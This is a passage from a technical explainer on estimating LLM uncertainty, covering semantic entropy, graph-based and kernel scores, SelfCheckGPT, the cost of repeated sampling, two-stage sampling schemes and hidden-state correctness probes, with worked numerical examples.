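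These restrictions limit where published results apply. Kang and colleagues could test token-probability scores on GPT-4o-mini, but a customer of GPT-6 Astra cannot use any of them. Zong and colleagues faced the same restriction and could run the token-probability baseline on only one of their three models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose weights are public. An organization that hosts an open-weight model itself can compute every score in the table.

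Customers without logprobs can still compare several sampled answers. But according to OpenAI's guide, unless reasoning effort is "none", they must also remove the temperature and top-p settings, so they cannot control how much the answers vary.

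## Sampling several answers and measuring how far they agree

When a model is asked the same question several times, it tends to repeat its answer if it has learned the relevant fact and to vary it if it hasn't. Sampling methods therefore calculate an uncertainty score from how far the answers agree.

### From several answers to one number

The procedure has four steps: drawing the answers, comparing them, grouping them or recording how similar they are, and reducing the result to a single score. Testers make different choices at each step, and these affect the score.

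The tester needs a temperature above 0, because at 0 the answers would be identical and the model would always look certain, but a high temperature produces more wrong answers. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023), which introduced semantic entropy, got its best results on trivia questions at 0.5. A follow-up in *Nature*, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), used a temperature of 1 and found that the details of sampling made little difference. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (Herbold and Lemmerich, 2026) points out that changing the temperature in effect means using a different language model. Each extra answer requires another run of the model. Both papers on semantic entropy drew ten answers per question, and other studies have used from three to 20.

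The simplest way to compare two answers is by their words. Jaccard similarity divides the number of words the two share by the number that occur in either. It is quick but crude. For example, "Canberra is the capital" and "Canberra is not the capital" score 0.8 despite contradicting each other. Answers can also be compared by computing an embedding of each, a vector that points in a similar direction for texts with similar meanings, and taking the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) uses multilingual embeddings this way and groups answers whose cosine exceeds 0.75, a cut-off that native speakers helped to choose.

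An entailment model is a classifier that reads two texts and estimates the probability that the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. An LLM can do the same job with a suitable prompt. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for most of their tests because its judgments agreed well with those of human raters. Both methods need the question as well as the answers, because a one-word answer such as "Canberra" implies nothing by itself.

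In *Generating with Confidence*, Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023) compared sampled answers by word overlap, entailment and the absence of contradiction, and tried several formulas with each. They found that the choice of comparison mattered more than the choice of formula, and that entailment did best. One of their examples shows why the absence of contradiction is a weak test. A model was asked why the plague that struck Athens was so devastating, and its ten answers included "There's no cure", "a large flock of birds" and "because they were". Hardly any of the answers contradict one another, so the contradiction-based uncertainty score was low even though most of them were useless.

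Kuhn and colleagues group two answers together only if each implies the other. Their program takes the answers one at a time and compares each with one member of every existing group. If the answer matches a group's member, it joins that group; otherwise it starts a new one. This shortcut assumes that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Lin and colleagues note that an entailment model's outputs are not guaranteed to satisfy this assumption, so the groups can depend on the order in which the answers are processed.

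### Semantic entropy for ten answers

Suppose a model answers the question about Australia's capital ten times. Six answers name Canberra, three name Sydney and one names Melbourne, all in varying words. Two rough scores come from counting alone: the number of groups, which is three, and the share of answers in the largest group, which is 60%.

Semantic entropy uses the sizes of all the groups. If $P(C_i)$ is the probability of group $C_i$ and there are $M$ groups, then

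$$\mathrm{SE}=-\sum_{i=1}^{M}P(C_i)\log P(C_i)$$

The count-based form, which Farquhar and colleagues call discrete semantic entropy, takes the share of answers in each group as its probability. It needs only text. Here it gives

$$-(0.6\ln 0.6+0.3\ln 0.3+0.1\ln 0.1)\approx 0.90$$

The score is in nats because the logarithms are natural. It ranges from 0, when all ten answers agree, to $\ln 10$, or about 2.30, when all ten differ. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) divides the score by its maximum so that scores from different numbers of samples all fall between 0 and 1. Here the result is 0.39.

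The likelihood-weighted form needs token-probability access. It adds up the model's probabilities for the answers in each group and divides by the total over all the samples:

$$P(C_i)=\frac{\sum_{s\in C_i}p(s\mid x)}{\sum_{j}\sum_{s\in C_j}p(s\mid x)}$$

For $p(s\mid x)$, Farquhar and colleagues use the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so that answers do not count for less because they are long. Suppose this mean is 0.9 for each Canberra answer, 0.6 for each Sydney answer and 0.3 for the Melbourne one. The sums for the three groups are 5.4, 1.8 and 0.3, which give group probabilities of 0.72, 0.24 and 0.04. The entropy is 0.71, lower than the count-based score because the model also gave its most frequent answer the highest probabilities.

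The 2023 paper instead averaged $-\log P(C_i)$ over the groups with equal weight. For probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, this gives 1.34 rather than 0.90. Two implementations of semantic entropy may therefore return different numbers for the same answers.

Count-based entropy also tends to be too low when there are few samples, because rare answers may not appear in them. An answer that the model gives 5% of the time will be absent from about 60% of sets of ten samples. Even so, Farquhar and colleagues found that the two forms performed about equally well.

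### Deg and EigV: similarity without fixed groups

Grouping requires a yes-or-no decision on every pair of answers. Lin and colleagues give the example of asking which city had Zeus as its patron god. A model might answer "Olympia" or "Greece", which are neither the same answer nor completely different ones. They therefore measure how similar the answers are. They treat each of the $m$ answers as a point in a graph and link points $i$ and $j$ with a weight $W_{ij}$ between 0 and 1, which is the average of the similarity of $i$ to $j$ and of $j$ to $i$. The degree $D_{ii}$ of an answer is the sum of its weights, including its similarity of 1 to itself.

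Deg, named after this degree, is the average dissimilarity over all pairs:

$$U_{\mathrm{Deg}}=\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(m-D_{ii})=1-\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}$$

If similarity is 1 within groups and 0 between them, the weights in the Australian example add up to 6² + 3² + 1² = 46, so Deg is 1 − 46/100 = 0.54.

EigV estimates how many distinct meanings the answers contain. It uses the eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ of a matrix called the normalized graph Laplacian:

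$$L=I-D^{-1/2}WD^{-1/2},\qquad U_{\mathrm{EigV}}=\sum_{k=1}^{m}\max(0,1-\lambda_k)$$

When the graph has separate pieces, this matrix has one eigenvalue of 0 for each piece. In the example, three eigenvalues are 0 and the other seven are 1, so EigV is 3. With intermediate similarities, EigV can be a fractional number.

Other ways of dividing ten answers show how the three scores differ:

| Group sizes | Count-based semantic entropy | Deg | EigV |
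|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8, 1, 1 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 3 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 3 |
| 4, 3, 3 | 1.09 | 0.66 | 3 |
| Ten groups of 1 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 10 |

When every similarity is either 0 or 1, EigV equals the number of groups of matching answers. It is therefore the same when one answer dominates and two others appear once each as when three answers are almost equally common. Entropy and Deg differ between these cases.

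### Kernel language entropy

Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, combined entropy with degrees of similarity. Their method represents the answers by a kernel $K$, a symmetric matrix of similarities that has no negative eigenvalues and whose diagonal adds up to 1. The score is the entropy of its eigenvalues:

$$\mathrm{KLE}=-\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lambda_i\log\lambda_i$$

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) explains that a graph with many disconnected groups has several large eigenvalues and a high entropy, while a fully connected graph has one dominant eigenvalue and a low entropy.

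Nikitin and colleagues proved that a suitable kernel reproduces semantic entropy exactly. For the Australian example, that kernel has 0.1 in every cell linking two answers from the same group and 0 elsewhere. Its nonzero eigenvalues are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the score is again 0.90.

The heat kernel, $K_t=e^{-tL}$, did best in their tests. Here $L$ is now the simpler matrix $D-W$, and they rescale the kernel so that every diagonal entry is $1/m$. Similarity spreads along the links of the graph as heat would, and $t$ sets how far it spreads. With weights of 1 within groups and 0 between them, the score for the example is 1.06 at $t=1$ and approaches 0.90 as $t$ grows. If weak links connect all the groups, a large $t$ merges them and the score drops towards 0. Nikitin and colleagues therefore choose $t$ by checking how quickly the entropy drops on artificial graphs, which needs no labelled answers.

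### SelfCheckGPT and scores for a particular answer

Semantic entropy, EigV and kernel language entropy each give one score to the whole question. Deg can also score each answer separately, using $D_{jj}/m$, which is 0.6 for each Canberra answer, 0.3 for each Sydney answer and 0.1 for Melbourne. A system can use these scores to choose among the samples as well as to decide whether to answer.

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, scored each sentence of a longer passage. The model writes the main passage at a temperature of 0 and then $N=20$ more passages at a temperature of 1. One version uses an entailment model to estimate the probability that sample $S^n$ contradicts sentence $r_i$, leaving out the "neither" class, and averages over the samples:

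$$S_{\mathrm{NLI}}(i)=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}P(\text{contradict}\mid r_i,S^n)$$

Another version asks an LLM whether each sample supports the sentence. A "yes" counts as 0, a "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the score is again the average. If the ten samples above were used to check a separate main answer, "Canberra" would score 0.4, because six samples support it and four do not, and "Sydney" would score 0.7. The remaining versions compare sentences by their embeddings, test whether the passages give the same answers to multiple-choice questions, or check how common the sentence's words are in the samples.

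Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write Wikipedia-style passages on 238 subjects and labelled the 1,908 sentences for accuracy by hand. SelfCheckGPT identified false sentences considerably better than token-probability scores did. But 73% of the sentences contained something false, so flagging every sentence would have had 73% precision. The precision figures therefore do not carry over to a system that makes fewer errors.

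Ready-made software now computes most of these scores. *UQLM* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source Python package that computes count-based semantic entropy, the number of groups and several similarity scores for any chat model. The package reports each score as a confidence between 0 and 1, but users still have to calibrate these confidences on labelled answers, as Lin and colleagues did with their scores.

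### The first results and what later work changed

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on open models from the OPT family with up to 30 billion parameters. They used about 8,000 questions from each of two datasets, TriviaQA and CoQA. In CoQA, the model answers from a supporting passage. With the largest model, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. Counting the groups alone gave 0.79 and 0.66. On TriviaQA, the ten samples had 3.89 distinct meanings on average when the model's answer was wrong and 1.89 when it was right.

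The *Nature* study moved to full-sentence answers from six Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models on five datasets, covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, search queries and school mathematics. Farquhar and colleagues withheld the supporting passages so that the models would make enough mistakes to study, and used GPT-4 to judge correctness. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790. Ordinary entropy, computed over the same kind of samples without grouping them by meaning, had an AUROC of 0.691, so the grouping raised the AUROC by about 0.10. P(True) scored 0.698, and a classifier trained on the models' hidden states scored 0.687.

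Later researchers replaced one part of the procedure at a time. Lin and colleagues didn't use token probabilities but still performed well against the likelihood-weighted form. On TriviaQA with the first LLaMA model, their Deg measure had an AUARC of 0.853, compared with 0.792 for semantic entropy, but with Llama 2 semantic entropy was slightly ahead, at 0.940 to 0.931. Discarding the half of the first LLaMA model's answers with the higher uncertainty by Deg raised accuracy from 62% to about 90%. Ou and colleagues later found that Deg and EigV were the best overall of the 21 methods they compared.

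Nikitin and colleagues compared kernel language entropy with semantic entropy across 12 models and five datasets, and kernel language entropy did better in most of the comparisons. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.77 for semantic entropy. But with a 40-billion-parameter Falcon model on Google search questions, semantic entropy did better, with 0.78 compared with 0.76.

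Other methods change how answers are grouped or sampled. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) drops the entailment model and groups answers by the distances between their embeddings, but it still weights the groups by sequence probabilities, so a user who sees only the model's text cannot run it as described. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) changes how the model generates samples so that they cover more meanings. Some researchers avoid sampling at the time of use by training probes to predict semantic entropy from a model's activations.

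### Rewording the question

Farquhar and colleagues sent the model the same prompt each time, so its answers varied only through random sampling. Real users may word the same question differently. In Herbold and Lemmerich's example, someone who wants to know the capital of Scotland may type a full question or just "capital scotland". Prompt-perturbation methods change the input between samples and then measure agreement in the usual way. Xia and colleagues describe methods that paraphrase the question, insert meaningless characters such as tabs and line breaks, or alter the system message, which contains the model's general instructions.

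Ou and colleagues list several methods of this kind, including SPUQ, Self-Detection and SAC³, all of which work with text-only access. ICE, also on their list, first generates several clarifications of the question, which helps to distinguish uncertainty caused by an ambiguous question from uncertainty caused by missing knowledge.

Rewording a question can reveal that the answer depends on the phrasing, which repeated sampling of the same prompt would miss. But a paraphrase that slightly changes the question's meaning can cause disagreement that doesn't reflect the model's uncertainty. When comparing published scores, it helps to know which procedure produced them. Xia and colleagues' general diagram of semantic clustering includes paraphrased prompts, although the two original papers on semantic entropy did not use them.

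### A repeated mistake looks like certainty

If all ten answers had been "Sydney", semantic entropy and Deg would be 0 and EigV would be 1, the same values as for ten correct answers. *Position* (2026), whose subtitle calls uncertainty quantification in LLMs "just unsupervised clustering", treats graph measures such as EigV as implicit grouping. "Unsupervised" means the method has no information about which group is right.

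Farquhar and colleagues claim only that their method, semantic entropy, helps detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes names the correct protein variant and sometimes a similar one, even though the prompt is the same. They say the method does not help with errors a model has learned from its training data, such as common misconceptions. They also argue, from its good results on ordinary test questions, that a large share of the errors on those questions were arbitrary.

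That proportion may be shrinking. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) separates errors that vary between samples from errors that a model repeats. As models grew larger, the varying errors became much less common, while the repeated errors stayed about as frequent or increased. All four types of detection method in the study had trouble with the repeated errors.

Post-training can also make answers more uniform. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) drew ten answers to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions. All ten answers fell into one group on 40% of the questions when grouped by word overlap and on 79% when grouped by embeddings, so the result depends heavily on the grouping rule. Where all ten answers fell into one group, sampling scores had an AUROC of 0.5 because every question got the same score. Token entropy still had a weak signal on those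 questions, with an AUROC of 0.603. The version of Qwen3-14B without post-training gave a single group on only 1% of questions.

A score of zero therefore means only that the model repeats itself. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* notes that token probabilities could in principle catch some of these cases, if the model gives a low probability to an answer it keeps producing. *Too Consistent to Detect* reports better results from adding evidence from a second model's hidden states, since different models often repeat different mistakes.

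### Grouping errors and questions with several right answers

The method can also fail in the opposite way, giving a high score when the model is not uncertain. Kuhn and colleagues checked their entailment-based grouping by hand on 300 generated answers and found it 92.7% accurate on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. The grouping errors can change a score considerably. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave 1 October 1998 and others only 1998. The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the program put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer.

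Suppose that six of ten samples give the date, three give only the year and one gives a different year. The scores depend on how the program treats the first two groups:

| Date and year count as | Count-based semantic entropy | Deg | EigV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different answers | 0.90 | 0.54 | 3 |
| Half similar | Not applicable | 0.36 | 2.3 |
| The same answer | 0.33 | 0.18 | 2 |

The middle row shows the graph measures' result when entailment is 1 in one direction and 0 in the other. For another test, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser rule, which groups two answers if at least one implies the other and neither contradicts the other. That rule would group the date with the year. It would also let a vague answer such as "a city in Australia" join either the Canberra group or the Sydney group, so a loose rule can hide real disagreement.

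Better grouping does not help when a question has several correct answers that differ in meaning. Lin and colleagues give the example of asking what year the Philadelphia Eagles won their latest Super Bowl, as of 2023. The game was played in February 2018 but belonged to the 2017 season, so both years are defensible. If a model gives each year five times, count-based semantic entropy is 0.69, the same as for an even split between a right answer and a wrong one. A system that abstains above a fixed threshold would treat both cases the same way.

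## What repeated sampling costs and what it gains

A sampling score requires several answers to every question. The user pays for the output tokens of the extra answers, the repeated reading of the prompt, and the calls that compare the answers, and also waits longer for the score.

### A budget for ten extra answers

*LLM Inference Serving* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the systems that run LLMs, describes how a model handles a request in two phases, prefill and decoding. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt and stores intermediate results for each token in a key-value cache. During decoding, it uses that cache to generate the answer.

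Suppose a provider charges one unit per input token and five units per output token. A 1,000-token prompt with a 200-token answer then costs 1,000 + 5 × 200 = 2,000 units. Ten extra answers, each requested separately, bring the total to 22,000 units, or 11 times the cost of the single answer.

All eleven answers start from the same prompt, so one cache can serve them all. If the provider reads and bills the prompt only once, the total is 1,000 + 11 × 1,000 = 12,000 units, or 6 times the single answer. In general, with a prompt of $P$ tokens, $A$ output tokens per answer, an output price of $r$ and $k$ extra answers, the cost relative to a single answer is

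$$1+k\,\frac{rA}{P+rA}$$

The fraction is the output's share of the cost of a single answer. Sharing the prompt therefore saves a lot when the prompt is long and the answer is short, but almost nothing when the model writes a long chain of reasoning that the provider bills as output.

| Request | Single answer | With ten more, prompt read each time | With ten more, prompt read once |
|---|---|---|---|
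| 1,000-token prompt, 200-token answer | 2,000 units | 11 times | 6 times |
| 10,000-token prompt, 200-token answer | 11,000 units | 11 times | 1.9 times |
| 1,000-token prompt, 5,000 tokens of reasoning, 200-token answer | 27,000 units | 11 times | 10.6 times |

Many real bills will fall between the figures in the last two columns. If a provider charged a tenth of the normal price for a prompt it had already read, ten extra answers would make the first request cost 6.5 times as much. Methods that reword the prompt can reuse it only up to the first changed token. They lose little of the saving if the reworded question comes at the end of a long prompt, but all of it if they change a system message at the start.

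The delay depends on whether the model generates the answers in sequence or in parallel. Eleven answers of equal length take about eleven times as long as one if they are generated in sequence. Li and colleagues explain that decoding a single request leaves much of a graphics processor idle, so servers process many requests together. Parallel samples can therefore finish in little more time than the slowest one needs, if the server has spare capacity and enough memory for the tokens each answer adds to the cache. The system can't compute the score until the last sample is complete.

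Repeated sampling takes even more compute for agents, which are systems that let a model act over many steps. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that drawing $k$ samples at each of $T$ steps takes about $k\times T$ generations, so ten samples at each of 50 steps means 500. They note that, for this reason, deployed systems favour signals that need little compute.

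### Comparing the answers

Ten samples make 45 pairs, so checking entailment in both directions takes 90 calls. With 20 samples, it would take 380. Deg and EigV use every pair, but the grouping procedure for semantic entropy needs fewer calls when the answers agree. If all ten match, nine comparisons, or 18 calls, are enough.

These calls add little cost when a small entailment model makes them. *Clustered Self-Assessment* (2026), which proposes its own sampling method, attributes most of the overhead to generating the samples and describes the entailment model as lightweight. Using an LLM as the judge can cost much more. Suppose each check reads 500 tokens (two 200-token answers plus 100 tokens for the question and instructions) and returns one token. At the prices above, 90 checks by the same model cost about 45,000 units, twice as much as all eleven answers. Even the 18 checks for ten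 matching answers cost about 9,000 units.

Published cost labels can hide these differences. Ou and colleagues rate methods as low, medium or high in cost, and define repeated sampling as medium. Yet their table rates Deg and EigV as low when these methods compare answers by word overlap, and as medium when they use an entailment model. Both versions need several sampled answers. The table also rates a probe trained to predict semantic entropy as high because of its training, although the trained probe adds almost no computation per question. A buyer needs to know the number of generations and comparison calls per question, and how much computation any training requires.

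### Where two widely usable figures come from

In their discussion of open problems, Liu and colleagues write that sampling methods cost $12,000 per million queries for models with trillions of parameters and improve AUROC by at most 0.02. They cite a source for each figure, but neither source supports the figure as stated.

The reference for the $12,000 cost is Li and colleagues' survey of serving systems, which covers memory management, scheduling, cloud deployment and ways to reduce spending. The survey contains no dollar figure and does not discuss uncertainty scores, so the origin of the $12,000 is unknown.

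The amount is plausible for some systems. It comes to 1.2 cents per query, enough for the eleven short answers above at about $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.73 per million output tokens. At $2 and $10, a million queries would cost $4,000 with one answer each and $44,000 with ten extra answers each. Adding 5,000 tokens of reasoning to every answer would raise the $44,000 to $594,000. A cost per million queries means little without the token counts, the number of samples and the prices.

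The figure for the gain comes from *Efficient and Effective Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs* (Xiong, Santilli and colleagues, 2024), a workshop study published by Apple. It compared methods on six datasets, with six models and two ways of prompting. Sampling methods beat single-answer methods by no more than 0.02 AUROC in over 65% of settings. Liu and colleagues left out the 65% figure and so presented 0.02 as an upper limit for all settings. If each combination of dataset, model and prompting method counts as one setting, there were 72, and the gain could have exceeded 0.02 in as many as 25 of them.

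Some users may care most about the settings where sampling helps. Xiong and colleagues found that sampling had a clear advantage only on tasks that require knowledge. A company building a system for factual questions should therefore expect more from sampling than the typical result suggests, while one working on mathematics has less reason to use it.

Liu and colleagues also write that hybrid methods "could" reach 90% of maximal performance with 10% of the computation, but they report no test of this projection. They name two signals that take little computation and that such a hybrid might combine: attention variance and the clustering of hidden states. For attention variance, they cite a 2018 paper, which predates the current generation of LLMs. For the clustering of hidden states, they cite the paper on kernel language entropy, a method they list in their table as needing several generations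 and an additional model.

The 90% figure is also ambiguous. If the best method has an AUROC of 0.80, 90% of its performance could mean 90% of that score, which is 0.72, or 90% of its improvement over guessing (0.50), which gives an AUROC of 0.77.

### A large gain over stated confidence, a smaller one over token probabilities

Repeated sampling can in principle show how a model spreads its probability across answers. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) points out that the probability of a single answer does not show how the rest is spread. If a model gives a particular sentence naming Canberra a probability of 0.3, the remaining 0.7 could belong to other sentences naming Canberra or to sentences naming Sydney. A few more samples would help tell these cases apart.

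The best recent evidence for a large gain from repeated sampling comes from Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*. They tested five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on factual questions and mathematics problems. For each question they drew ten answers at a temperature of 0.8 and measured how much the answers agreed. They also prompted the models for a stated confidence and trained probes on the models' activations to predict whether the sampled answers would disagree.

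Their analysis splits the Brier score into parts. With $\bar y$ as the overall accuracy,

$$\mathrm{Brier}\approx\text{reliability}-\text{resolution}+\bar y(1-\bar y)$$

Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy within bins of similar confidence, so despite its name, lower is better. Resolution is the average squared distance between each bin's accuracy and the overall accuracy. It is high when the confidence score separates questions the model gets right from those it gets wrong, and zero when the score is the same for every question.

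All three signals were available for 842 test questions, of which the models answered 28% correctly:

| Signal | ECE (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Sampling had twice the resolution of stated confidence and the best Brier score, even though its calibration error was about twice as large. A constant confidence of 28% would have a Brier score of 0.202. Stated confidence improved on that by 0.031 and sampling by 0.056. Ghosh and colleagues explain that stated confidence, after calibration, stayed close to the average accuracy. In nine of the ten combinations of model and question set in this comparison, it never went above 0.5. Staying close to the average keeps the calibration error low but doesn't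 identify many correct answers.

The researchers conclude that sampling takes about ten times as much computation as a single inference. This figure matches the number of samples, but they did not report measuring tokens or time. The comparison also covers only ten of the study's 30 combinations of model and question set, all of them using small models from one family.

Stated confidence was a weak alternative to repeated sampling in these models. Ghosh and colleagues asked for it as a percentage, as one of five labels such as "FAIRLY_CONFIDENT", and as a choice between answering and passing when a wrong answer lost two points. Rank correlations between the three measures ranged from −0.07 to 0.25, where 1 means the same order. The models stated a confidence of at least 90 in 87% of the percentage responses, but in over a quarter of those cases they passed when given the choice.

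This helps reconcile the study with Xiong and colleagues' much smaller gain. Sampling can be far better than asking a small model for its confidence while barely improving on token probabilities. Ou and colleagues' results for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on TriviaQA show both. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.58, semantic entropy 0.70 and perplexity 0.71. In that test, semantic entropy would have gained nothing for a user who could already compute perplexity from token probabilities. A sampling score such as Deg, which needs only text access and also reached 0.70, would have been much better than stated confidence for a user without those probabilities.

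Single-answer scores did better in one setting. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) tested eight models that had to call software functions, for example to look something up or carry out a transaction. On a combined set of simple tasks and tasks with several available functions, the negative log-probability of one greedy answer had a normalized risk-coverage area of 0.36, compared with 0.51 for semantic entropy (lower is better). The standard errors were about 0.08 and 0.12, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but these results give no sign that the extra sampling improved the score.

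Xiong and colleagues also found that different types of score correlate only moderately, which suggests that they detect different errors. In their experiments, a simple combination of features from a single answer matched or outperformed the best existing methods. Users who can see token probabilities therefore have a strong reason to try several low-compute scores together before generating extra samples. Fitting the weights of the combination requires labelled answers.

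Whether a small gain is worth the money depends on the cost of an error. At $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, ten extra short answers add 4 cents to a question. If a wrong answer costs $10 to fix, sampling pays for itself when it prevents at least one more error per 250 questions than the cheap score does. With 5,000 tokens of reasoning per answer, the added cost rises to 54 cents per question, and sampling must prevent at least one more error per 19 questions or so.

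### Returns diminish as samples are added

Each extra sample takes about as much compute as the one before but adds less information. Suppose 60% of a model's answers to a question would agree with its main answer over unlimited samples. With $k$ samples, the standard error of the observed share is $\sqrt{0.6\times0.4/k}$, so halving it takes four times as many samples. The table also gives the chance of missing another answer that the model produces 20% of the time.

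| Extra samples | Cost, prompt read each time | Pairs to compare | Standard error of the share | Chance of missing the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 times | 1 | 0.35 | 64% |
| 4 | 5 times | 6 | 0.24 | 41% |
| 8 | 9 times | 28 | 0.17 | 17% |
| 16 | 17 times | 120 | 0.12 | 3% |

Going from two samples to four takes two more answers and reduces the standard error by 0.10, while going from eight to 16 takes eight more and reduces it by 0.05. Ranking can stop improving sooner, because once the noise is small compared with the differences between questions, reducing it further rarely changes their order.

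*Clustered Self-Assessment* tested these four sample sizes with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on two sets of factual questions. Most of the methods improved as the number of samples grew, but the paper's own method did well with only a few samples. It adds a step in which the model rates a set of choices, and getting the probabilities of those choices takes a single output token.

*Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues, 2026) observes that random sampling on short questions often returns duplicate answers, because the model puts most of its probability on a few strings. The paper also found that uncertainty scores for the same question varied considerably between runs. A system that abstains when the score passes a threshold could therefore answer a borderline question in one run and abstain in the next. The paper proposes using beam search instead, which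 keeps several of the most probable partial answers at each step and so produces distinct candidates.

*Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling* reduces the same waste by changing how samples are generated. An entailment model penalizes continuations that would repeat the meaning of earlier samples, which reduces the number of samples needed. Both remedies require control over decoding, so they suit organizations that host their own models better than customers who only receive text.

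### Sampling only the doubtful questions

A two-stage scheme computes a score that takes little compute for every answer and draws more samples only when that score is poor. If 20% of questions get a poor score and each of those gets ten more answers, the average compute per question is 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3 times that of a single answer, or twice if the extra answers share the prompt. The other 80% of questions take no longer to answer than before.

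These figures assume that the first score is free, as perplexity is when the provider returns token probabilities. P(True) adds to the cost because its second query repeats the prompt and the answer. With 50 tokens of instructions, that query adds about 1,255 units to the original answer's 2,000, raising the average from 3 to 3.6 times the cost of the original answer. If the prompt is cached and free to reuse, P(True) adds only 255 units.

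The first score limits how accurate the whole scheme can be. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 70 of them correctly, and the first score flags 20 answers, of which 15 are wrong. Abstaining on all 20 leaves 80 answers, 65 of them right, for an accuracy of 81%. A perfect second stage would restore the five right answers among the 20, so the system would give 85 answers, 70 of them right, for an accuracy of 82%. The system would still give the 15 wrong answers that the first score missed, because it samples only the flagged questions.

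In this example, the second stage mainly reduces unnecessary abstentions, which can be valuable if each abstention sends a question to an expensive expert. A user who mainly wants fewer released errors should first measure, on labelled answers, what share of the errors the first-stage score flags. Also using repeated sampling on a random 5% of the unflagged questions would raise average compute from 3 to 3.4 times the baseline and show how often the model's repeated answers to those questions disagree.

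Liu and colleagues suggest extra sampling only for high-risk outputs such as medical diagnoses. Selecting outputs by the harm an error would do also covers answers that the model gives with unwarranted confidence, which a low-compute uncertainty score can miss. The two criteria can be combined by sampling repeatedly for every high-stakes question, and for other questions only when the score indicates high uncertainty.

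Customers with text-only access can build a similar scheme from sampling alone. The system draws two extra answers and stops if both match the main one. Otherwise it draws eight more. If it stops early on 70% of questions, it generates an average of 1 + 2 + 0.3 × 8 = 5.4 answers per question, about half as many as if it always drew ten extra. But stopping early misses some doubtful answers. When only 60% of samples would match the main answer, the first two will both match it 36% of the time.

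## Reading uncertainty from the model's internal states

An organization that hosts its own model can look for signs of uncertainty in the numbers the network computes while generating a single answer. This takes almost no extra computation, but many of the methods need training data first.

### What full access adds

A language model passes every token through a stack of layers. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, has 28. After each layer, every token has a hidden state, which in this model is a vector of 3,584 numbers. A layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. These components read the hidden state and add their outputs to it. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the hidden state after layer $\ell$ is

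$$h^{(\ell)}=h^{(\ell-1)}+\sum_c \Delta h_c^{(\ell)}$$

where $\Delta h_c^{(\ell)}$ is the output of component $c$. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by a matrix to get the logits.

With full access to a model, researchers can read its hidden states, its component outputs and the attention weights in each head. None of these is itself an uncertainty score, so most methods train a small model to produce one. Liang and colleagues reviewed 41 methods that read hidden states. In 34 of them, the score is a proxy for something defined at a later stage, such as whether the answer is correct.

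### Building a correctness probe

A correctness probe is a small classifier that predicts from a hidden state whether an answer is wrong. To build theirs, Liang and colleagues gave three open models 3,000 questions from each of three datasets and recorded each model's greedy answer. On the two open-ended datasets, an answer counted as right if it matched a listed answer, ignoring capitalization, articles and punctuation. Otherwise, an entailment model checked whether the two meant the same thing. This check was needed for fewer than 4% of questions.

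The program then saved the hidden state at the last token of each answer. The simplest probe is a logistic regression, which computes

$$P(\text{wrong})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Training fits the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ to the labels. Liang and colleagues followed this with a small neural network of 256 units on the open-ended datasets.

With 3,584 inputs and fewer than 3,000 training questions, a probe can fit the training labels by chance. Compressing the hidden state reduces that risk. For the Qwen models, the researchers kept only the 128 directions along which the hidden states varied most.

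They chose layer 17 for all three models, using questions kept apart from both the training and the test questions. Trying all 28 layers on the test questions and reporting the best would make the result partly due to luck.

Ghosh and colleagues ran further checks on their probes, which predict whether sampled answers will disagree. They retrained the probes on shuffled labels to measure the score expected by chance. They also trained a probe on the input to the first layer at the last prompt token, which carries no information about the particular question, so its AUROC should be about 0.5. It reached 0.634 for one combination of model and question set, which they dropped. An earlier version of their software had kept recording after the model began to answer, so probes meant to use only the prompt also had information from the output. Errors like this are easy to make and can inflate a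 result considerably.

### Semantic entropy probes need no correctness labels

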